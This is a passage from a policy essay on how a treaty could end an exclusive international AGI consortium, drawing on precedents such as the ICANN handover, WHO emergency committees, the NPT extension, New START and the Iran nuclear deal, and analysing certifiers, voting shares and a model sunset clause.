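ICANN submitted the plan in March 2016, and the NTIA found in June that it met the criteria. Politics affected the timing. Congress had barred the NTIA from spending money on giving up its role, and the agency extended the contract by a year. Senator Ted Cruz campaigned against the transfer, and four states sued to stop it. A federal judge refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 30 September 2016. The government would have had to act to keep its role, so the lack of agreement in Congress did not prolong that role.

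The handover worked, but it is weak evidence that an AGI monopoly could end safely. The United States gave up a mainly clerical role, and the same people kept running the system the next day. Ending an AGI monopoly would bring in new developers whose mistakes might be irreversible.

### Keeping the list short and reachable

A long list of conditions may be unreachable even if each one looks reasonable. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of being met when members hold their review, a list of seven has a 21% chance of being met in full, and a list of 12 has a 7% chance. In practice, conditions may be met or missed together, which would improve the odds. But Bosnia shows that a single unresolved dispute can block the ending.

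Members should be wary of any sunset condition that a government can block by doing nothing. If the treaty required every member to have a working licensing authority before the consortium ended, a country that profited from the monopoly could preserve it by never passing the necessary law. The treaty could instead require that working authorities cover, say, 95% of the world's advanced chips. A small state could then no longer block the consortium's end, although the United States or China still could.

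New dangers will appear during the monopoly, so a completely fixed list of conditions for ending it would be unsafe. The way ICANN's reforms were divided suggests how to limit additions. A new condition would delay the ending only if opening the field before meeting it risked irreversible harm, and the other additions would become duties for the new licensing authorities. For example, a newly discovered way to hide training runs from inspectors would justify a delay, but a shortage of retraining programmes would not.

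The three cases also suggest that verifiability deserves more weight than Finke gives it. The League's conditions described good government quite accurately, but the Commission could not properly check them and accepted assurances from a country that wanted to leave. Verifiable conditions would not have solved Bosnia's political dispute, but they would have made it harder to change what counted as the rule of law. For AI, drills and planted violations are more useful than declarations because they test what institutions do, though an institution may still behave differently once the monopoly ends. Members would need to keep the inspectors and the power to suspend licences after the ban ended, so that they could respond if a government broke its promises, which the League could not do in 1933.

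## Who should decide that the conditions are met?

A certifier is the person or body whose decision that a sunset condition is met has legal effect. Most of the evidence would come from the consortium's own laboratory, and nearly every possible certifier would gain or lose from the decision. The choice of certifier matters most when the evidence is mixed, because a certifier with a stake in the outcome can then defend either conclusion.

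### Six candidates

| Certifier | Access to evidence | Expertise | Interest in the outcome | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The consortium | Complete | The best available | Managers would lose a monopoly; researchers might gain from an open market | Weak, since it would judge its own case |
| Member states | Through delegates, inspectors and spies | Uneven, and likely to shrink as experts join the consortium | Strong, and different for leaders and followers | Good at home, weak in countries outside the treaty |
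| Independent expert council | Whatever the treaty guarantees | High | Careers, grants and loyalty to past employers | Good on facts, weak on how much risk to accept |
| Outside evaluators | Direct, if they can test the models | High in testing, narrower elsewhere | More developers would mean more clients | Weak on their own |
| UN Security Council | None of its own | Little | Permanent members have AI ambitions of their own | Can bind nearly every state, but many resent the veto |
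| The public | Only what others publish | Low on technical questions | Everyone bears the risk | The strongest, if people are well informed |

The consortium's staff would know about near-misses that never reached a written report, so any certifier would need their testimony. That testimony could be biased for or against ending the ban, because managers would lose power when it ended but a researcher might be able to start a very valuable company. Members therefore could not correct for the bias by assuming that the consortium always exaggerates the danger of opening the field.

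Governments can check some claims for themselves. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would support separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, because neither country is likely to trust the other. Intelligence services are good at finding hidden data centres but have much less experience of judging whether an alignment method works. They also often cannot show other governments how they know something.

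An expert council would struggle to stay independent. After ten years of exclusivity, most people with experience of frontier models would be current or former consortium staff. The council would need their practical knowledge, but they would be reviewing their own past work.

Outside evaluators depend on the consortium for access, which gives them a reason not to offend it, but they would get far more business from an open field with 20 developers than from a single laboratory. Members could weaken both incentives by guaranteeing access in the treaty and paying the evaluators from a common budget.

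Of the candidates, only the Security Council could bind countries that never joined the consortium. Forethought's note compares its project with a global one led by the UN. MacAskill concedes that the UN version would be more legitimate, but considers the risk of stalemate in the Security Council a drawback.

The public could decide through referendums or national parliaments. Officials would have to keep some of the evidence secret, since a full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would help others break them. Voters would then have to rely on experts they trusted, but they could still say how much danger they would accept without reading the test records.

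### The finding and the decision

Experts can estimate how much another year of exclusivity would reduce the chance of catastrophe, but weighing the harm of a catastrophe against the harm of a year's delay is a political judgement.

Suppose an expert council estimates that waiting another year to open the field would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Two governments could accept this estimate and still disagree about whether to wait. A government that considers a catastrophe 100 times as bad as a year's delay should wait only if the reduction is more than 1 point, so it will vote to open the field. A government that considers a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad has a threshold of 0.1 points, so it will vote to wait.

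The wording of governments' question to the council determines who really decides. If they ask "Is it safe?", the experts must choose an acceptable level of risk, and that choice may look like a scientific result. Governments keep the choice if they instead ask how likely a catastrophe is, or whether a method has passed specified trials.

In practice the separation would be imperfect. Experts have to decide which scenarios to test and what to assume where they have no data, and cautious experts can raise their estimate at each step. The honest range might also be very wide. If the council put the reduction between 0.02 and 2 points, either government in the example could use the report to justify voting either way.

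Finke would instead have the organisation that works out the conditions also determine later whether the world has met them, but the parties would have to approve the conditions first. He expects some governments to worry about AI much more than others, so he thinks requiring all the parties' approval would guard against conditions that were too lax or too strict. If unanimity looked unlikely, the parties could name a smaller group whose approval would be enough. One weakness is that the organisation would be applying conditions it had drafted itself, so it would have an interest in overlooking their flaws.

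### How the WHO ends an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) already uses this division. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease, a committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who then decides when an outbreak becomes a "public health emergency of international concern" and when it stops being one.

The COVID-19 emergency began on 30 January 2020. At its fifteenth meeting, the committee recommended ending it, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, ended it the next day, according to CIDRAP's *WHO ends COVID-19 public health emergency, warns continued health threat*. He said the disease had killed someone every three minutes during the previous week, which comes to about 480 people a day.

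The committee's report (WHO, 2023) describes how its members reached their advice. An ethics officer first reminded them to disclose any personal, professional, financial, intellectual or commercial interests, and found no conflicts. The members then considered whether the pandemic was still an extraordinary event, still endangered other countries through its spread, and might still need a coordinated international response.

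Some of the evidence favoured ending the emergency. Deaths and hospital admissions were falling, many people had immunity, and the circulating variants did not seem to cause more severe illness. But the WHO still rated the global risk as high, and countries were sending it much less surveillance data than before. The committee acknowledged that the virus might evolve in unexpected ways, but concluded that COVID-19 was no longer "unusual or unexpected" and that it was time for long-term management.

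That reasoning would be dangerous in an AGI treaty. A threat can stop being extraordinary just because it has lasted a long time, and governments could get used to frequent AI accidents in the same way. A sunset condition should therefore refer to the size of the danger, not how unusual it is.

The WHO's handling of the aftermath is a better model, because ending the emergency did not end everything that depended on it. Along with the decision, Tedros issued temporary recommendations on vaccination, surveillance and preparedness, and planned another committee to advise on permanent ones. Medical products that the WHO had authorised for emergency use stayed authorised. The emergency committee also noted that he could reconvene the experts if the situation worsened.

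The same procedure can keep an emergency in force for more than a decade, as it has with polio. The WHO declared the international spread of polio an emergency on 5 May 2014 and asked for a reassessment every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* (2026). The committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026 and unanimously found that the emergency continued, as The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic* reported. It met again on 30 September.

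The experts had a good reason to continue the polio emergency because the virus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan, so its length does not necessarily mean that it had become entrenched. Frequent reviews ensure that somebody looks at the evidence, but they do not make an ending more likely if the evidence stays the same. They can also become routine. The committee is small, and WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that eight of its nine members attended in January 2026. WHO did not announce the result of the May meeting until 25 August, about when the next review was due.

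The polio committee also sets criteria for deciding that a country is no longer infected, and then has the country monitored for a further 12 months, according to TravelHealthPro's *Polio* (2026), a page from a British travel-health service. Another body, whose work appears in the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026), is responsible for certifying that the disease has been eradicated. An AGI treaty could likewise use one panel to review the monopoly every few months and another to certify that the underlying problem was solved. That way, the experts who had defended the monopoly at every review would not be the only ones judging whether it was still necessary.

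A single official can act even when experts are divided. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency in July 2022 although most members of the WHO's emergency committee opposed it. Governments tolerate this much discretion partly because WHO recommendations are not binding. Ending an AGI monopoly could shift military and economic power between countries, and the United States and China seem very unlikely to leave that decision to one official.

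### One country with 52% of the votes

In Forethought's project, members would decide by voting in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founding members 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies could not vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, which include treaty amendments and the release of model weights, would need two-thirds. The United States could always block these, because no combination of the others could exceed 48%. MacAskill accepts American dominance on ordinary matters so that the project is feasible and decisions are quick. The two-thirds rule is meant to constrain American power over the most important decisions.

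It might not do so. The draft does not explain what happens to votes attached to shares that companies own. If nobody else receives those votes and they drop out of the total, the American share rises to

52 / (100 − n),

where n is the percentage of equity that carries no vote. This reaches two-thirds when n is 22. Companies could buy up to 23%, so the United States could end up able to make major decisions alone.

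| Equity without a vote | American share of the votes | Can the United States pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | No |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | No |
| The 23% for sale, if companies buy all of it | 67.5% | Yes |
| Both | 77.6% | Yes |

It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. Some of those countries would not be members, and the draft lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership. If the 10% carries no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points to give the United States two-thirds of the votes.

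The note's summary of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, a further safeguard that the draft treaty omits. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of at least five others, and any four founders could block a decision. If negotiators copied the draft treaty as written, they could accidentally leave out the main check on American power.

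Encryption might provide another check. MacAskill proposes dividing the encrypted model weights among the founding members, if technically feasible, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Even an American supermajority could not then publish the weights by itself, though it could still let American companies train their own models.

The United States might not need a supermajority to change the compute threshold, because the draft's list of major decisions does not mention such changes. If they count as ordinary decisions, the United States could raise the threshold so far that it no longer restricted anyone, or refuse every increase. It might also be able to choose the expert committee whose ruling that AGI exists would start the five-year clock. The draft would be much safer if it classed threshold changes and committee appointments as major decisions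 and included the requirement for founders' agreement.

### The same veto can preserve or destroy

The effect of blocking a decision depends on what happens by default. Suppose the United States has 52% of the votes and any decision about exclusivity needs two-thirds. If exclusivity continues until members vote to end it, the United States can keep it in place indefinitely. If exclusivity lapses unless members vote to renew it, the United States can end it by refusing to renew.

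The Security Council shows both effects. *Vetoes and the UN Charter* (2022) points out that a veto, and often just the threat of one, halts a resolution that responds to atrocities. A veto can stop an intervention from starting, but it can also keep an existing measure in place by blocking the resolution that would end it. The legal scholar David Caron called this second power the "reverse veto".

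His main example was the sanctions on Iraq. The Council imposed a sweeping trade embargo in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. After the war, the Council made ending the ban on Iraqi exports depend mainly on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Because the Council had to agree that Iraq had done this, any of the five permanent members could keep the embargo in force, even if the other 14 members wanted to lift it.

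American officials said sanctions should stay while Saddam Hussein ruled, a condition the Council had never set. The embargo lasted until May 2003, after American-led forces had overthrown him. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, which gave good reason for doubt, but under the voting rule, one permanent member's doubts were enough to keep the sanctions in place.

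Caron suggested that the Council could avoid the problem by including an easier voting rule for ending a measure in the resolution that creates it. It has to do this at the start, because a member that benefits from the reverse veto is unlikely to vote to give it up later.

The UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea had the opposite default, closing unless its mandate was renewed each year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions had no end date and stayed in force. An AGI treaty with a permanent ban but temporary inspectors could similarly leave a ban that nobody was checking. The Iran nuclear deal's "snapback" also relied on a default, with sanctions returning unless a vote prevented it.

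Finke's recommended agreement would end after five years. If the parties had not agreed on conditions for relaxing it by then, they could extend it by two years or terminate it. An extension would need the parties' consent, so the agreement would apparently lapse by default, and a government that wanted to race could end it by rejecting every proposal. Finke also warns that if an agreement could end only once a certain state had joined a global AI project, that state could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

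As long as opening AGI development to outsiders too early could be irreversible, the safer default is for the consortium to continue if its members can't agree to end it. But members who profit from the monopoly would also profit from deadlock. Members could reduce that advantage by requiring the consortium to stop training stronger models whenever a vote to end it failed, while keeping the ban on outsiders. A government that blocked the ending for commercial reasons would then lose something. However, the rule would also reward any government that wanted AI development to stop altogether.

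### Dividing the job

The best design gives each body the work it is suited to. The consortium would have to hand over its models, test results and accident reports, and let its staff speak freely to outside evaluators, who would also run their own tests. An expert council would then publish a report that estimates the added risk from opening the field, with a range and any dissenting views, and states which of the treaty's technical conditions the world had met. Member states would decide whether to accept the risk, after parliaments and the public had had time to read the report.

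States could not lift the ban unless the council found that the technical conditions were met. If it did, they would have to hold a vote, but could still vote against lifting the ban. Lifting it would require two-thirds of the voting shares and two-thirds of the founding members. Each country's share would be capped below one-third so that no government could block the decision alone.

Requiring two approvals makes a premature ending less likely, but it also makes a justified one harder. Suppose the council and the member states would each wrongly approve an unsafe opening 10% of the time and rightly approve a safe one 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both would approve an unsafe opening 1% of the time and a safe one 64% of the time. Giving the evaluators a third veto with the same error rates would lower these figures to 0.1% and 51%. In reality, the errors would overlap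 because everyone would depend on evidence from the same laboratory, so extra approvals would add little protection if the consortium hid a serious failure well enough.

The cap on votes is probably the hardest part to negotiate. MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the votes because he doubts it would join on much weaker terms. Scher and colleagues keep their Executive Council small for a similar reason, and so that it can act quickly. A large power might accept a right to delay the ending by, say, one year if it publishes its reasons, instead of a permanent veto. Even then, a formal vote might not settle the matter, because half of the computing power in Forethought's project would be on American soil, so the other members would need the United States to cooperate whatever the result.

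The expert council might also be too cautious, because it would clearly be blamed for approving an opening that led to disaster, while few people would blame it for another year of monopoly. Members could require a new finding every year and let a very large majority of states, perhaps four-fifths, override a refusal. But governments are most likely to reach such a majority when they are all impatient to start building, which is also when a refusal would be most valuable.

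## How can an ending be written into a treaty?

A vote to end exclusivity has legal force only if the treaty provides for one. If the drafters leave out terms for ending the treaty, as Hausenloy and colleagues did for MAGIC, general international law applies and makes the treaty hard to end.

### A treaty with no end clause

States set out those rules in 1969 in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Three of its articles would matter most to a consortium:

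- Article 54 lets a treaty end, or a member leave, in the way the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on ending or leaving. A state may leave one only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least 12 months' notice.
- Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do.

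Under Article 54, a single member could keep a consortium with no end clause in force indefinitely by withholding its consent. Article 62 offers little help, because states can invoke it only in exceptional circumstances, according to Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*. Hungary tried to use Article 62 in the 1990s to abandon a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, arguing among other things that environmental knowledge had advanced. The International Court of Justice found in 1997 that such advances were not completely unforeseen. A solution to alignment would be even less surprising, because the consortium exists to find one.

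Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. But negotiators already discuss that danger, so a court could well hold that they had foreseen it.

The convention makes it much easier to suspend a treaty after a violation. Under Article 60, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, each of them may suspend the treaty for itself. A secret AGI project would probably qualify, so one member's cheating could give every other member a legal excuse to start its own project. Article 60 also lets drafters write their own rules for breaches into a treaty, and the drafters of a consortium treaty should do so.

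### Four designs

A treaty can set a fixed term, so that exclusivity ends on a given date whatever has happened by then. Nobody can dispute whether that date has passed. But to choose the date, negotiators have to guess how long the research will take at the time when they know least about it.

A renewable term also has an end date, but members may vote to continue past it. They can use what they have learned since signing to decide, although any government whose vote is needed can demand something in return. If members may renew only once, the arrangement is a fixed term with a longer maximum, while unlimited renewals could make it permanent.

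Condition-triggered expiry takes effect when a specified condition is met, rather than on a set date. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap includes such a clause. Under the treaty, an international agency sets the cap and researches how to control powerful AI. The agency may remove the cap once it has "compelling evidence" that "they" can create and use human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Read literally, "they" refers to the agency, so evidence that one careful agency can build superintelligence safely would be enough to let everyone try. The word "may" also allows the agency to keep the cap even if it has this evidence.

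Under deferral, the parties agree on restrictions now and on a procedure for deciding later what would end them. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (unrelated to the convention on treaties), which committed states mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, Finke would instead apply the restrictions from the start and postpone only the rules for lifting them, because AI develops quickly and ozone loss was slow.

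### Finke's comparison

Finke's July 2026 paper is the most direct treatment of the problem so far. It assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computation used in training, while some states outside the agreement have a smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI. Signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

He judges conditions for relaxing the cap by four criteria. Accuracy is whether the condition shows that the risks have been dealt with, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. Verifiability is whether all signatories can tell, from evidence they trust, that the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully. His ratings follow.

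| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
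| Deferral to a later decision | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" combines safety research with society's ability to cope with effects of AI such as cyberattacks or unemployment. Finke suggests that this condition might require each government to submit a contingency plan. He leaves two ratings for deferral blank because they depend on the conditions that the parties eventually choose. Some of the other ratings are debatable. For example, the rating of precedent for a treaty with no condition is low in the paper's text but medium in its table.

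Finke doesn't add up the ratings, but a rough calculation shows that the ranking depends on how the criteria are weighted. The calculation counts low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and multiplies these scores by 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order of priority (accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability, precedent). Progress in preparedness then comes first with 23 points, ahead of the absence of incidents with 21 and a fixed time limit with 19. If all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, and preparedness gets 8. Governments that care most about judging the risk accurately should therefore prefer a condition, while those that mainly want something simple and familiar should prefer a date.

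His recommendation combines several types:

- The agreement ends after five years.
- During that time, the parties set up an organisation that proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society.
- If the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.
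- A party may withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice.

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which an outside state that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. Signatories need to be free to respond before it catches up. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale centre allows 12 months, but Finke chooses a notice period of four months to match the fastest frontier facility so far. This is short by the standards of international law, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010. Miotti's treaty requires six months' notice, and the agreement by Scher and colleagues requires 12.

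Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly because states outside the treaty might build frontier AI. If none had a realistic chance of doing so, he would leave the clause out, partly because states have used such clauses controversially. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a withdrawal that many states still do not recognise.

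The five years are harder to justify. Finke gives no estimate of how long safety research will take, and does not say whether the parties could extend the agreement a second time. He also mentions an alternative to capping computation, a ban on dangerous abilities such as self-replication, which might make relaxation conditions unnecessary. The ban would stop applying to a system once developers had made it safe by removing the ability. But nobody yet knows how to define these abilities in a way that developers can't evade.

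### From a cap to a monopoly

Finke's cap applies to everyone. A monopoly has a ban and a permitted developer, which changes several of his conclusions.

Raising a universal cap loosens the agreement for all signatories at once. Under a monopoly, members could raise the limit for the consortium alone, which would strengthen its position, or for outsiders, which would weaken its position. The treaty therefore has to specify which limit a condition would change. An accurate condition would also have to cover how outsiders behave.

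One row of Finke's table, the condition of a global AI project, does not apply because an exclusive consortium would satisfy it on its first day. Finke accepts that such a project would still need rules for when its own restrictions should begin and end.

Leaving a consortium is also harder in practice than leaving a universal cap. Under a cap, a country keeps its own laboratories and can resume roughly where it stopped, as can its rivals. A country that has handed its frontier work to a consortium might have the same legal right to withdraw, but it would start far behind the consortium. Finke rates a fixed term as medium on sovereignty, which therefore looks generous for a monopoly unless departing members receive some of the consortium's knowledge.

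The end of exclusivity would also differ from the end of a cap, under which no participant has legally been allowed to move ahead. When exclusivity expired, one laboratory would already have the strongest models, and it might keep a monopoly in practice for years unless the treaty required it to share them or stop.

### Twenty-five years, then forever

Of the major arms treaties, the NPT comes closest to creating an exclusive right. It recognises five members as nuclear powers, and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the nuclear powers commit to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty was originally temporary.

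The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in March 1970. As the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* describes, Article X required a conference 25 years later to decide whether the treaty would "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for one or more further fixed periods. The decision needed only a majority of the parties. Article X did not list letting the treaty end as an option, and it did not specify what would happen if the conference failed to choose.

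Countries without nuclear weapons used the decision to bargain. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that Arab states, led by Egypt, made their agreement depend on progress towards universal membership and on action over Israel's nuclear programme. It also reported that governments that wanted a permanent treaty had the votes but feared that the treaty would lose authority if they forced this through by a narrow majority. The conference avoided a vote. Instead, the draft decision that the United Nations (1995) circulated recorded that "a majority exists" for indefinite extension. Alongside it, the conference adopted two other decisions, one on stronger reviews and one on principles for disarmament, and a resolution on the Middle East.

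Governments lost that bargaining power when they made the treaty permanent. Review conferences still meet every five years, but no government can now threaten to let the treaty lapse. The conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without agreement, each because of a single regional dispute, which in 2026 concerned Iran (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). The last conference to adopt a final document was in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026).

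Many countries without nuclear weapons wanted the 1995 extension because the treaty keeps their neighbours from building bombs, so it would be unfair to call it a trick by the nuclear powers. But members of a consortium should expect a single large decision to favour permanence when the danger remains and the alternative is unclear. Before the vote, they would do better to ask for firm commitments with dates and consequences than for promises to be kept afterwards.

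### One extension only

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, took effect in February 2011 with a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to the full five years in early 2021, days before the treaty would have expired.

On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations. The treaty expired in February 2026, having used its only permitted extension. That May, negotiators at the NPT conference removed from their draft a direct call for talks on a successor, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

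The same report cites an estimate that the United States and Russia held 90% of the world's 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, so the danger had not passed when the treaty ended. It ended because its terms capped extensions, and members of a consortium that copied the cap could lose their ban in the same way. Finke's two-year extension would carry this risk if the parties could use it only once.

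### Dates and inspectors in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used both dates and a finding by inspectors to set when its terms would end. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The limits lasted for different periods: about ten years for the number of centrifuges that enrich uranium, 15 for the level of enrichment, and up to 25 for some monitoring.

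Further sanctions relief was due eight years after the deal's adoption, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The IAEA never reached that conclusion, but the relief was due at eight years even without it. UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme expired on schedule in October 2023, although Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, well above the deal's limit of 3.67%. Britain, France, Germany and the EU nevertheless kept their own sanctions.

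A consortium's treaty could end exclusivity on a fixed date or on a certifier's finding, and the effect would depend on whether it said "whichever is earlier" or "whichever is later". With the first wording, exclusivity would end by the fixed date even if the certifier had found nothing reassuring. With the second, it could not end without the finding, so a certifier that never made one could preserve the monopoly forever.

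The deal also allowed the old UN sanctions to return. Any remaining participant could report serious non-compliance to the Security Council, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote. The United States tried to use the mechanism in 2020, but most of the Council said it had given up the right by leaving the deal in 2018. Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. The Council did not vote to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned a month later.

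The mechanism worked legally, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. It did not restore the nuclear limits, which had broken down years earlier, and Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. A similar clause could let members of a consortium reimpose the ban if they had lifted it too soon. It would be useful against a licensed company in a known data centre, but not against copies of a model that had already spread.

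### Patents and company charters

Arms treaties mostly restrict everyone who signs them. Patents and trading charters give one party an exclusive right, so they are closer to a consortium in form, though far less is at stake.

A patent normally lasts 20 years from the application. The inventor has to publish how the invention works, so competitors can prepare and start selling as soon as the term ends. A fixed end date suits patents because the monopoly is a reward, and the length of the term determines how large the reward is. Ending a patent too early or too late loses someone money but seldom causes deaths. A consortium could not publish dangerous methods, but it could deposit them with the certifier so that licensed developers would not have to start from nothing.

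Drug patents show how to write an extension that nobody has to bargain over. Companies lose part of their term to testing and official review, and American law gives some of it back:

extension = ½ × time in clinical trials + time in regulatory review.

A drug that spent four years in trials and one in review would get a three-year patent extension. The extension cannot exceed five years or leave more than 14 years of protection after approval. An AGI treaty could likewise extend a deadline only by as long as a defined obstacle, such as a member's refusal to admit inspectors, had delayed the evidence. But the member responsible might want the delay, so the treaty would also need a penalty for causing it.

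A company can keep its monopoly after its original patent expires by patenting improvements. The main American patent on Humira, an arthritis drug, expired in 2016, but competitors did not enter the American market until 2023 because the drug's maker held many later patents. A consortium could prolong its monopoly in a similar way if exclusivity covered whatever counted as "frontier" at the time. Members could release every existing model and still have a monopoly on the next generation.

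The English East India Company had a renewable monopoly. Elizabeth I gave it the sole right to English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope in 1600, for 15 years. Her successor made the grant indefinite in 1609, but kept the power to cancel it with three years' notice. Parliament later returned to fixed terms, and its renewals gradually took the monopoly apart:

- In 1793 it renewed the charter for 20 years but made the company reserve some shipping space for private merchants.
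- In 1813 it opened most trade with India to other British merchants and left the company its monopolies of tea and of trade with China.
- In 1833 it ended those too, but let the company govern its Indian territories for another 20 years.

Each renewal of the East India Company's charter let Parliament remove part of the company's monopoly without abolishing the whole. Members of an AGI consortium could likewise use renewals to remove some classes of AI system from its exclusive control. But the company's trade monopoly still took more than two centuries to end, and the company sometimes paid for extensions, as in 1744, when it lent the government £1 million. Merchants in ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow also pressed Parliament to open the trade. Under a ban on AGI development, few outside companies might have the money and experience to make a similar case.

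### One clause, three futures

Most of these precedents fail either because a temporary right continues by default or because a necessary restriction lapses when the parties can't agree. A consortium's treaty could reduce both risks by giving the ban and the laboratory different defaults. The model clause below does this, with a hypothetical start date of January 2030.

1. An expert organisation proposes conditions for ending exclusivity within two years, and members approve them by a two-thirds majority. If they have approved none after five years, the organisation's latest draft applies.
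2. When the expert council finds that the conditions are met, members vote within 90 days. A two-thirds majority replaces the ban with licences. If the vote fails, the consortium trains no stronger models until members vote again a year later.
3. The consortium's permission to train stronger models lasts five years. It then lapses unless a two-thirds majority renews it, for up to two years at a time.
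4. The ban on outsiders continues until members lift it under paragraph 2.
5. If inspectors confirm a frontier project outside the treaty, a simple majority may restore the consortium's permission for up to 12 months. A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice.

In the first future, researchers solve alignment early. Members approve the conditions in January 2032, and outside teams pass their trials the following year. The council reports in March 2033, and members have to vote by June. If they agree, exclusivity ends about 18 months before a fixed five-year term would have ended it. Under Finke's timetable, the organisation might still have been writing the conditions. Members could not use the clause to respond to a breakthrough in 2031, because the conditions would not yet exist, but they should be wary of a solution that nobody has had time to attack. If misuse or theft remained a serious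 danger, the council could not make its finding, and the ban would stay even though alignment had been solved.

In the second case, the experts are still divided in January 2035 over whether the method will work on stronger models, so there is no finding and no vote on the ban. The consortium's permission to train is due to lapse unless two-thirds of the votes favour renewal. If only 60% do, the consortium has to stop training, but it may still run, test and share its current models. Members who want progress then have a reason to fund better evidence, and the critics' failure to close the consortium isn't enough to let it keep training.

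The drawback is that members with slightly more than a third of the votes could halt frontier development everywhere. Requiring only a simple majority would avoid this, but in Forethought's project the United States could then renew the permission alone, indefinitely. Stopping would also make the ban harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold during a two-year pause, and members would have to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^23 to keep the ban equally strict.

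In the third future, a country outside the treaty starts to build a frontier data centre during that pause. The Vienna Convention offers no legal way to stop it, because under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented. Suppose construction takes four months, training takes another three, and inspectors confirm the project two months after construction starts. A simple majority could then restart the consortium almost at once, five months before the rival finished.

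A member that gave notice on the same day would be free in month 6 under Finke's four-month rule, a month before the rival finished, but not until month 14 under the model clause. The longer period makes sense only because the consortium, unlike Finke's signatories, can respond on everyone's behalf. The extra time also lets the other members secure the chips and secrets that a departing member might take. The treaty could keep some duties in force after a member leaves, as the Energy Charter Treaty does by protecting existing investments for another 20 years.

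Governments that wanted to restart development could exaggerate a rival's progress, so the restored permission requires confirmation by inspectors and expires after a year. A majority could also block the restart while the rival keeps building. A member that fears defeat would then face a 12-month wait to leave the treaty and might break it instead.

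## Would a temporary monopoly refuse to end?

A treaty can set a date or condition for ending exclusivity, but the people in charge at the time have to carry it out, and they may not want to. International organisations that outlive their purpose usually do so lawfully, because their members keep renewing them. They seldom defy the states that created them. A consortium could also last through repeated renewal, but if it had AGI, its leaders might be able to ignore a vote to close it.

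### How a temporary body outlives its purpose

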